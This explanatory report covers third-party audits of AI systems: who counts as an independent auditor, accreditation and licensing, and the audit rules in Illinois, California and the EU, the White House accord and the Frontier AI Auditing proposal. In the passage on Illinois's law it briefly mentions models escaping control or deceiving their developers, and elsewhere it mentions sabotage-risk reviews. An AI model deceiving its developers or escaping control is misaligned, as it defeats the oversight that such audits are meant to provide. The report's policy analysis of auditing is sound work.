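# Independent Third-Party Audits of AI Systems: Accreditation, Conflicts of Interest and the Role of Affected Communities

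## What a third-party AI audit is and who vouches for the auditor

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against a stated criterion, with a reported conclusion. In a third-party audit, the examiner comes from outside that organisation. The idea comes from accounting and product safety, where outside checks have long been routine. It caught on in AI in the 2010s, after journalists and academics found racial disparities in criminal risk scores and face recognition. Lawmakers in New York and Brussels have since written outside audits into law. The systems at issue range from software that ranks job applicants, flags welfare claims or scores borrowers to frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models. In each case, a company says that its system is fair, is safe or handles personal data carefully, and people who cannot check the claim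 themselves want someone else to check it.

Suppose a supermarket chain gets more job applications than its staff can read. It buys a software vendor's tool that scores each application, and recruiters call the applicants with the highest scores. The vendor promises that the tool treats applicants alike, whatever their sex or ethnic group. The supermarket has no good way to check this. The applicants are even less able to, and many of them will not know the tool exists. So the vendor hires an audit firm to examine the tool and write a report.

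### Auditee, auditor and reader

In accounting, *The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), identifies the parties to an assurance engagement as a practitioner, a responsible party and the intended users of the report. The usual terms in AI are the auditor, the auditee (the company or agency whose system the auditor examines) and the people who rely on the auditor's report. Under the framework that ICAEW describes, the work counts as assurance only if at least one of those people is someone other than the auditee, so a report that only the auditee reads is private advice.

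The vendor wants a clean report quickly, without its code or training data leaking to rivals. The audit firm wants its fee and the next engagement. It also wants a reputation for accuracy, since clients won't pay much for an opinion that nobody believes, and it wants to avoid legal liability. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that auditors who work without standard practices risk liability for false assurance.

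An audit's readers want to know different things. The supermarket wants to know whether the tool will land it in court, and a regulator whether it breaks the law. A rejected applicant wants to know whether the tool marked her down for something that has no bearing on stacking shelves. An audit can answer the supermarket's question without addressing the applicant's, so the choice of reader has to come before the choice of test. ICAEW holds that an auditor needs at least a typical reader in mind, because without one the auditor may be unable to judge whether the criteria suit the audit.

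The applicants are an affected community, meaning people subject to a system's decisions or outputs, whether or not they use it. They are not party to any contract in the story. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of policing software, whose makers naturally attend to the police officers who use it, although residents of the neighbourhoods being watched may want something else.

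### What makes it an audit

Suppose a firm runs ten thousand past applications through a hiring tool and finds that women score a little lower than men on average. This is an evaluation, meaning a test or measurement that need not apply a criterion or reach a verdict. It becomes an audit when the firm compares the result with a rule, threshold or standard, called the audit criterion, and reports whether the tool meets it. For a hiring tool, the criterion might be a minimum impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary standard from ISO/IEC, adds that somebody must define the requirements before the audit begins. Otherwise the auditor or the client could look at the results first and pick a rule that the tool passes.

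Lam and colleagues define audit criteria strictly, as conditions that a system must jointly satisfy and that an auditor can verify or observe. The auditor must be able to give an unambiguous opinion on each one. They want the audit to end in a determination such as pass or fail, because readers can act on one, whereas a risk assessment may end in an open-ended list of concerns. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) also requires a specific set of criteria, but only "findings and recommendations" at the end. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents on AI audits that look beyond the model to the system around it. About a third of the documents described audits with a pass/fail or similar categorical result, and fewer than half used the word "auditor". The review covers only part of the literature, but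 it suggests that much work is called an audit without anyone being clearly responsible for reaching a conclusion.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "assurance" to "audit". They use "audit" to mean a check on a system's outcomes, mostly done after release and somewhat punitive. "Assurance" also covers how people built the system, continues throughout its life and aims to improve it. The distinction is real, but few others observe it, and many audits examine organisations as well as outcomes.

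How the auditor reaches a conclusion matters more to the reader than the label. The firm can test the hiring tool itself, or it can inspect the vendor's own tests and judge whether the vendor did them properly. Lam and colleagues, who have audited hiring tools professionally, use the second approach. They argue that an auditor who does the testing isn't independent enough to judge it, though they grant that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping. The supermarket should want to know which kind of audit it is getting, because if the firm only inspected the vendor's tests, possibly nobody outside the vendor has ever run the tool.

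An audit is also limited by how much access the auditor has to the system. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit applications and read the scores. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the system's internals, including the model's weights (the learned numbers that produce its outputs) and its training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, reports that most current third-party evaluations have only black-box access.

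### Who counts as a third party

An audit of an AI tool by the vendor's own staff is widely called internal or first-party, but there is less agreement on what to call an audit by a firm the vendor hires.

The ISO/IEC standard classifies checkers by their interest in the product. The provider is the first party. Anyone with a user's interest in the product is the second party, so the supermarket would be doing a second-party check if it tested the tool before buying it. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. A paid audit firm can qualify if the vendor does not control it. The standard counts consumer groups and product regulators as second parties because they speak for users, which may seem odd to readers coming from the AI debate.

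Much of the AI literature instead classifies auditors by whether they have a contract with the audit target. Costanza-Chock and colleagues call contractors second-party auditors and reserve "third party" for people with no contractual relationship to the target. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, do the same, and place the big accounting firms among the contractors. Raji and colleagues follow the older convention, in which a third party is an ostensibly independent body engaged to do the audit, and they note that the terminology is uncertain. Inioluwa Deborah Raji co-wrote both of the 2022 papers, although their definitions could classify the same firm differently.

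| Source | Audit firm that the vendor pays | Journalist whom the vendor did not hire |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Third party if independent; first party if the vendor controls it | Third party, absent a user's interest |
| Costanza-Chock and colleagues | Second party | Third party |
| Hartmann and colleagues | Second party | Third party |
| Raji and colleagues | Third party, but arguably not "external" oversight | External oversight, not conventionally an audit |
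| Lam and colleagues | External auditor if strong safeguards against conflicts of interest exist; otherwise internal | Useful scrutiny, but no audit without adequate access |
| Kim and colleagues | Third party | Third party |

Kim and colleagues define a third party most loosely, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this would include employees on other teams in the same organization, though they clearly mean people outside the organization.

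People have publicly disputed what counts as a third-party audit, particularly for hiring tools. The screening company pymetrics paid outside academics to audit its product. They examined its code, tested it on deliberately biased data, and published their methods and results in a paper with several pymetrics employees as co-authors. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recount that when the company advertised a peer-reviewed "third-party audit", many members of the research community where the paper appeared signed an open letter objecting to the label. Their objection is understandable, because ordinary readers take "third-party" to mean that the auditor had no stake in the result, and will feel misled if they later learn of the funding, however good the testing was.

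A *commissioned audit* is carried out by an outside body that the auditee chooses and pays. An *outsider audit* is carried out by researchers, journalists or civil society groups whom the auditee did not hire, such as the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 analysis of a score that predicted reoffending. "Third-party" on its own covers both, though most laws that use the phrase refer to commissioned audits. Outsider work counts as an audit here even when the outsiders see only inputs and outputs, provided they judge the system against a stated criterion and report their conclusions. Excluding such work would settle a large part of the argument by definition.

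### The chain from the tool to the state

Say the firm reports that the hiring tool passes. The supermarket has never heard of the firm. Why should it believe the report?

The vendor makes claims about its hiring tool, and an outside auditor or certifier assesses the tool. Certification is a written statement by an outside body that a product, system or organisation meets a standard. An audit may end in such a certificate or simply in a report. An accreditation body examines the certifier but does not test the tool again. Accreditation is its formal recognition that the certifier is competent and impartial. Britain's national accreditation body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS).

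Accreditors also need someone to vouch for them. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), they work to an international standard for accreditors, and accreditation organisations from other places may peer-review them. Governments can also officially recognise an accreditation programme, which *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists as a separate step above accreditation. But accreditors need not have government backing, because ISO/IEC allows their authority to come from the state, contracts, market acceptance or the scheme's owner. "Accredited" on an audit firm's website could therefore mean a lot or very little, depending on who accredited the firm.

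Governments can also vouch for auditors more directly. In the European Union, member states designate organisations, called notified bodies, to assess products before they go on sale. Several US bills would create independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies licensed or officially recognised to check AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* takes the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board as a possible template. This non-profit corporation, which Congress established in 2002 to oversee audits of company accounts, sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and disciplines auditors for misconduct.

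Each party in the chain vouches only for the one below it, and only on the matter it examined. A vendor may hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. That certificate concerns how the vendor runs its business. It doesn't show that this tool ranks women fairly, although a hurried buyer could easily think it does. Adding more parties creates a problem that the accounting scholar Michael Power named the "regress of mistrust". As Lam and colleagues describe it, trust moves from the company to the auditor, who then needs auditing too. In practice, the regress stops at a body that people are willing to trust, or can at least vote out.

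The systems for vouching for AI auditors are mostly still being built. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market. It also found some certifications of competence in the field, but their quality was hard to judge and none came from an organisation accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). UKAS has been developing accreditation for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. For much else, including the audit of a particular hiring tool, the government judged the underlying standards too few and too narrow for accreditation to raise quality much in the near term. BCS, the British institute for IT professionals, reports that a consortium the government has since launched is to write a code of ethics and a skills framework for the would-be profession.

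### Four words that people mix up

Standards bodies such as ANSI use "certification" for products, processes and people, and "accreditation" for the organisations that test, inspect and certify. Writers on AI use the terms more loosely. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommend considering the "accreditation of algorithmic auditors", they may well mean individuals, whom a standards body would certify rather than accredit. In the wider sense, accreditation is any formal recognition by a higher body that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial.

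A licence is legal permission, so where the law requires one, an unlicensed firm may not do the licensed work at all. An unaccredited firm may still sell audits but have a harder time winning clients. A licensing authority therefore has far more power than an accreditor over who can audit. In NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability from a US Commerce Department agency, the main American accountants' body calls for professional licensure of AI auditors. NTIA warns that credentials that are too stringent, or in too few hands, could restrict the supply of people able to do the work.

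Of the four terms, "registration" has the least consistent meaning. The UK government uses it to mean that an industry authority has measured a person's existing skills and experience against a professional standard. In certification, it can mean certifying a management system, and certifiers are sometimes called "registrars", according to an ISO text reproduced by ECIA, an electronics trade association. The US accounting board registers audit firms, which is closer to licensing them. Readers therefore need to know who registered an AI auditor and for what.

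### What people disagree about

These definitions leave the supermarket with three open questions. The first is whether anyone with a computer and some sample applications may audit the tool, or only firms that an accreditor or a state has approved. The second is who chooses and pays the auditor. In this example the vendor does both, which gives the auditor a reason to please it. The third is whose view of harm decides what the auditor looks for. The vendor may think of harm as a gap between two selection rates, while an applicant with a stammer may think of it as a video interview she had no chance of passing. The audit will cover her concern only if somebody asks her about it. In a participatory audit, affected people help set the scope, do the testing, judge the results or decide what follows.

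The main positions differ in which of these questions they put first. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for expert private auditors with deep access and an independent body to oversee them, and others would build a full accredited profession along those lines. Raji and colleagues emphasize outsiders whom the company does not control. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), a study of search engines, presents participatory auditing as an alternative to a market in which platforms pick their own experts. Some people would have public inspectors do the audits. Opponents of mandatory audits doubt that anyone is ready to do them well. The software company Databricks, for example, told NTIA that the field was not yet mature enough to support a legal requirement.

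## Laws and agreements that call for outside auditors

Several governments already require outside audits, though the field is still immature. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for yearly outside audits. In 2026, Illinois made audits compulsory for the biggest developers of frontier models, California wrote rules for auditors, and six companies promised the White House that they would use outside auditors. The first Illinois audits are more than a year away, so for now there is little to judge beyond the texts of the new rules and commitments.

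### Illinois requires an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law made Illinois the third state to put safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a note from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). It is also the first US law to require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent compliance audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The House voted 110 to 0 for the bill and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

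The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit requirement to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. This definition covers the leading labs but excludes nearly every other company, including the vendor of the supermarket's hiring tool.

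The Act also covers a narrow range of harms. It deals with "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The Act does not cover whether a model treats job applicants fairly.

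From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The audit duty starts on the same day or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with this part of the Act, including the requirement to follow its own framework.

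So the developer writes a good part of the audit criterion. Suppose a framework commits the company to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the model scores above a certain level. The auditor has to check whether staff ran the test and added any required safeguards. Nothing in the Act obliges the auditor to report that the company set the level too high. A cautious developer also has a reason to promise little, because the state can fine it for breaking its own framework.

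The framework is public, however, so critics can read it and object if it is weak, and a developer that materially changes it must publish a justification within 30 days. A stricter criterion would probably also have been hard to write. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, describes evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure as "notoriously difficult" to construct, and finds little agreement about the key risks. An auditor can at least establish whether a company did what its framework promised.

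#### The auditor's competence and independence

The developer picks the auditor and may pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment, or the amount, depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety.

No public body approves the auditor beforehand. The developer first judges whether a firm is competent, and the Attorney General could presumably argue in court later that the audit did not meet the law's requirements. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In US accounting, that phrase refers to an established body of rules. AI auditing has no equivalent, so two competent firms could interpret the phrase quite differently.

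The independence clause has gaps too. It does not limit how many years a firm may audit the same developer, and it does not expressly stop a firm from auditing controls that it helped to design. A court might treat a large consulting contract as a financial interest, but the Act does not define the term. Disclosure partly fills these gaps, because the auditor's report must list the people involved, any conflicts of interest they have and the firm's procedures for managing them. The lead auditor must sign the report.

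#### What the auditor sees and what the public sees

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer may impose security rules, such as on-site reading and limits on copying or taking notes. The Act does not specify whether "materials" includes the model itself, so an auditor who wants to run new tests, rather than read the results of the developer's tests, may have to negotiate for access to the model.

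Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Most commissioned audits are less open than this. But the developer decides what to redact, and even the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency are entitled only to the redacted version. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the 30 days could start late.

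A developer that skips the audit, withholds a required document or doesn't follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company barely large enough to be covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue. These companies will probably care more about their reputation than the fine, which makes the redactions important.

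Under one clause, a developer can meet Illinois's requirements by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if it requires independent audits that are at least substantially as strict. Following weaker federal rules would therefore not exempt a developer from the state's audit requirement, although Congress could still override that requirement directly.

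### California regulates the auditors

California's governor approved two acts on 9 September 2026 that regulate AI auditors, but neither requires AI companies to hire an auditor.

Under SB 813 as enacted (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to work out how an auditor can apply for designation as an independent verification organisation (IVO), what criteria it must meet and how it can lose the status. Universities and nonprofits can apply as well as companies. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed company's control. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", but the payment cannot depend on the findings.

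Applicants also propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. This makes sense because methods change every few months, but two designated IVOs could measure different things when examining the same model.

An earlier version of the bill would have given developers a strong incentive to hire an IVO voluntarily. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the successive drafts, describes a version in which a developer sued over personal injury or property damage would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care if a state-designated body had certified the model. The plaintiff could have rebutted the presumption. It would also have given developers a reason to seek the most lenient certifier. Legislators dropped the presumption, along with a later plan for a state AI standards and safety commission. Under the final text, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit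 over harm but does not decide it.

Only a voluntary mark of quality remains. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports that the bill's author and its sponsor, the organisation Fathom, describe it as the first state framework of its kind. The mark's importance will depend on customers, insurers and courts.

AB 1405 is stricter. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the same agency, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs for an AI system to comply with state law. To register, an auditor must pay a fee and submit contact details, any certifications it holds, a short description of its services and a standard operating procedure. Auditors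 do not have to pass an examination, and the registry must carry a notice that the state does not endorse anyone on it.

Under the two acts, an auditor must register to work, as with a licence, but registering proves very little about competence. IVO designation should prove more, but an auditor can work without it. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group whose staff testified for the California bills, is therefore too generous in describing the two acts together as creating a state licensing process.

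The conduct rules for registered auditors are stricter than those in Illinois:

- An auditor may not take on an audit if it has a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as one.
- It may not evaluate its own work, such as a control that it designed for the client.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client in a role with material responsibility for the matter under audit.
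- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while working on the audit.

An earlier draft would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit ended. The enacted version lets an auditor negotiate a job with the client as soon as the audit ends. The state deems licensed accountants to satisfy the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This gives accounting firms a head start in the market, and it is based on the assumption that rules written for company accounts will also work for AI.

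The audit report goes to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. The report must describe the audit's limits, including any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. Members of the public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can remove an offender from the registry after giving it a chance to correct the problem.

The act probably does not cover most outsider audits. It defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party. A journalist who tests a hiring tool's outputs for her own newspaper does not seem to fit that definition, and she is not examining internal controls. It is less clear whether the act would cover a researcher who used leaked documents to judge whether a company's controls met state law.

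The first auditors under the Illinois law will probably start work without a designation from either Illinois or California. Illinois developers must start hiring auditors in January 2028. California has until that same month to finish its criteria for IVOs, and its registry may not open until a year later.

### Virginia and Congress have got as far as proposals

As introduced, Virginia's HB 797 would have let an independent verification organization (IVO) apply for a licence from the state's IT agency, according to Virginia Public Access Project's *HB797* (2026), but legislators turned the bill into a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) tells that commission to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs is feasible, including whether measurable indicators of risk exist and what the scheme would cost. The commission will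 consider licensing only if it favours a framework. Its report is due by 1 November 2026, and a budget amendment, Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), set aside $25,000 for the work. The standards concern personal injury and property damage, so they too leave out fairness.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, groups independent verification, transparency duties and whistleblower protection for frontier AI in one subtitle. The draft has not become law, and by early December Congress had enacted none of the major frontier AI bills before it. Some of those bills would rely on government evaluators.

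### The White House accord

At the federal level, there is a promise of outside audits but no law requiring them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI). Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that, under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls that monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team that checks those controls. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" should then assess whether the controls are working. An independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems found.

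In principle, this question is more demanding than the one in Illinois, since a company can follow its procedures fully and still have controls that fail. But the accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so the audited firms will heavily influence the criteria.

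The accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. A firm might review controls that it had helped to design, or agree to a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does omit these points. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" adds to the difficulty, because an evaluation need not end in a verdict.

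In early December the companies, with SpaceX now standing in for xAI, agreed with the administration's AI task force on deadlines for meeting the promise, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee.

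Oddly, a company can meet every deadline by hiring an auditor a month before it has written the standards the auditor would judge it against. A good auditor could use the month to press for verifiable standards, while a less scrupulous one could help the client choose standards it already meets. Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing the audit.

### The EU lets most providers check themselves

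The EU AI Act of 2024 lets the providers of most high-risk AI systems assess their own compliance, although it is often thought to require outside assessors. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The provider carries out this assessment itself in seven of the Act's eight areas of high-risk use, including employment, education, credit and public benefits. The vendor of the supermarket's hiring tool could therefore sell it in Europe without an outside assessment, though regulators could investigate the tool afterwards.

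The eighth area is biometrics, which includes remote face recognition and emotion recognition. A provider may still assess its own system if it has fully applied the official European technical standards, called harmonised standards. If it has not, or if no such standards exist, it must go to a notified body. AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, follows the procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body. General-purpose models do not go through notified bodies. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate the models themselves, under the supervision of the European Commission.

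When the Act requires a notified body, it is stricter about the assessor than either US state. A national authority must first designate the body, which may not offer consultancy that conflicts with its independence. The body can examine the training and test data and, in some circumstances, the model's internals. The provider chooses and pays the body, unless police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use the biometric system, in which case a public regulator takes the body's place.

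The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Its requirements for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the harmonised standards were late, and amendments passed in 2026 postponed the requirements. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the eight listed areas and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

### How the schemes compare

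Virginia's study and the congressional draft have set up no audits, so the table leaves them out.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord | EU AI Act, where a notified body is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The client, if it wants an audit | The company | The provider, except for biometric systems for police and migration authorities |
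| Who pays | The developer; the fee may not depend on the result | The client; an IVO's fee may not depend on the result | Not specified, presumably the company | The provider |
| Who qualifies the auditor | Nobody in advance | A state agency registers auditors and may designate them as IVOs | Nobody | A national authority |
| Audit criterion | The Act's duties and the developer's own framework | Controls needed to comply with state law; IVOs propose their own methods | Whether the company's controls work | The Act's requirements |
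| What is published | A summary and a redacted report | Details of the auditor, not the audit report | No public report promised | Certificate details for many systems, in an EU database |
| Role of affected people | None in the audit; anyone may report a safety incident | The state may consult civil society on the criteria; anyone may report an auditor's misconduct | None | None in the assessment; anyone may complain to a regulator |

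In most cases, people affected by these systems can only complain afterwards. California comes closest to hearing them earlier, but its agency need only consult "as appropriate" from a list that includes AI companies as well as consumer, labour and civil society groups. SB 813 requires the working groups that will help with the criteria to include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, but it reserves no seats for anyone else. In Illinois any member of the public can report a critical safety incident, but the definition covers harms like deaths, injuries and models that deceive their developers, so the applicant with a stammer would have nothing to report.

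## The case for an accredited audit profession

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire auditors, but no public body will have approved those auditors. To fill that gap, supporters of an accredited profession want AI auditors to train for the job, work to common standards and lose their credentials if they do it badly. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors published in January 2026, makes the fullest case for this and offers the most detailed plan.

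### Why experts should see the secrets

A developer has a reason to say that its new model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, whether or not this is true, because a delayed release costs money. Its safety staff may also come under pressure to approve the model on schedule. This is the reason for the paper's objection to companies "checking their own homework".

A qualified outsider should study the developer's evidence in confidence and publish a conclusion, as a financial auditor does with a company's books. To check the claim, an expert would want to see the developer's test questions and answers and run the model with its safeguards switched off. Giving the public the same access could help somebody build the weapon. The developer could also train its next model on any test that became public, which would make the test useless. Most readers also couldn't interpret the evidence.

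This argument is very strong for dangerous capabilities. It is weaker for the supermarket's hiring tool, because the vendor could publish selection rates by sex and ethnic group without endangering anyone. But an auditor may still need to see applicants' personal data, which should stay private.

Other industries have long relied on independent checks. Companies pay Underwriters Laboratories to test and certify their products because many customers avoid products without a trusted mark. Strict oversight has often followed a disaster. Drug makers, for example, did not need approval to sell a medicine until after a sulfanilamide product killed more than 100 people in 1937. The paper expresses the hope that AI can come under strict oversight without a disaster first. It also cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning against letting manufacturers certify their own products, and the collapses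 of Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients.

Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested AI models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This shows that outside experts can be useful, but it is weaker evidence for an accredited private profession, because the testers were public bodies.

The paper proposes an audit system that is "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen". It argues that most governments struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep up with new models, and that letting one institution both set the rules and carry out the inspections would concentrate power. But it also argues that private auditors without public oversight would drift into "compliance theater".

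### Eight principles

*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out eight principles for audits of frontier developers:

1. Audits should cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.
2. Auditors should examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.
3. Every report should state how much confidence it gives the reader.
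4. Auditors should have deep access to non-public information, under arrangements that keep it secure.
5. Monitoring should continue after the first report, and a conclusion should lapse when the facts behind it change. The paper wants "living assessments, not stale PDFs".
6. Auditors should be independent and expert, and should disclose their financial ties.
7. Auditors should follow a standard process that another auditor could reproduce, while choosing their own tests.
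8. Reports should have a standard structure. The company's board should get the full text and the public at least a summary.

Examining whole companies can reveal risks that an accurate audit of one system would miss. A company may guard its public chatbot well while its staff use a more capable model with fewer safeguards. It may also give the chatbot a new tool that makes misuse easier after the chatbot passes an audit. Two systems that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Even the best safeguards on a public product give little protection if a thief can copy the model's weights and run the model without those safeguards.

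The proposal covers companies that build frontier models and keep the weights private, but not companies that only build products on those models. Its four risk categories do not explicitly include discrimination. The supermarket's applicants would benefit only indirectly, if their tool ran on an audited model.

### The four assurance levels

How much a reader can conclude from an audit depends on how thorough it was. The paper therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and gives examples of the work each would involve.

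| Level | What the auditor does | What the reader can conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests one system for a few weeks or months, mostly from outside, and reads some internal documents | The auditor found no glaring problems in that system | Gaps between the documents and what staff actually do; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months with partial access to the internals of key systems, interviews staff and repeats some of the company's own tests | In the areas sampled, the company did what it said | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
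| AAL-3, high | Stays for years, with full access to all models, records of computing use and authority to look anywhere | The conclusion is very likely true of the whole company | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment |
| AAL-4, very high | Monitors continuously, checks the hardware itself and makes unannounced inspections, using several independent teams | The conclusion holds even if the company tried hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

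At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor might confirm that the company's own test results are sound and that it followed its release procedure. A newspaper could summarise both as "passed an independent audit", so it would help if reports displayed the level prominently. The level measures confidence in the conclusion, not safety, so an auditor could be highly confident that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

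The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It says that METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, carried out one of the first AAL-1 audits when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks. In some other industries, work at that level would not qualify as an audit. When the paper appeared, AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Both need new technology, such as ways to prove what a company used its chips for without revealing the company's secrets.

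The paper's very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. The leading labs can easily afford this. But the maximum penalty for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million, so a thorough audit could cost as much as the fine for skipping it.

### Who would audit the auditors

The plan includes an accreditation programme with several tiers. The first would require basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Specialists could then earn endorsements in fields such as alignment, cybersecurity or biosecurity. Firms could earn accreditation based on their credentialed staff and quality controls. People without credentials could still do limited technical work on an audit, so that newcomers could learn and the profession would not shut out talent. The plan emphasises recruiting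 academics, who often already have the technical skills.

A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US accounting board that Congress set up after Enron, would oversee the profession. It would write standards, subject to government approval, and could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. It might check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and comparing their conclusions. It could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. To keep any one government or industry from capturing it, several governments could appoint board members, many of whom would come from outside both AI and auditing.

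Setting up such a body would require legislation and probably take years. In the meantime, the paper proposes relying on pressure from customers, investors and insurers. It also recommends that these groups fund public reports on how many auditors there are and how good their work is.

A more basic difficulty with the proposal, which the paper acknowledges, is that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards for an auditor to apply. Illinois, for example, largely holds developers to their own promises. Accredited auditors would check those promises more competently, but accreditation would not make the promises stricter.

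Some of the co-authors also have an interest in the outcome. They include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate frontier models, of Fathom, which sponsored California's bill on independent verification, and of an insurer that certifies AI agents. These are people who know the work, so their involvement is no reason to dismiss the plan, but more auditing would be good for several of their employers. (The paper notes that not every co-author endorses every claim in it.)

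### Certificates for managing AI

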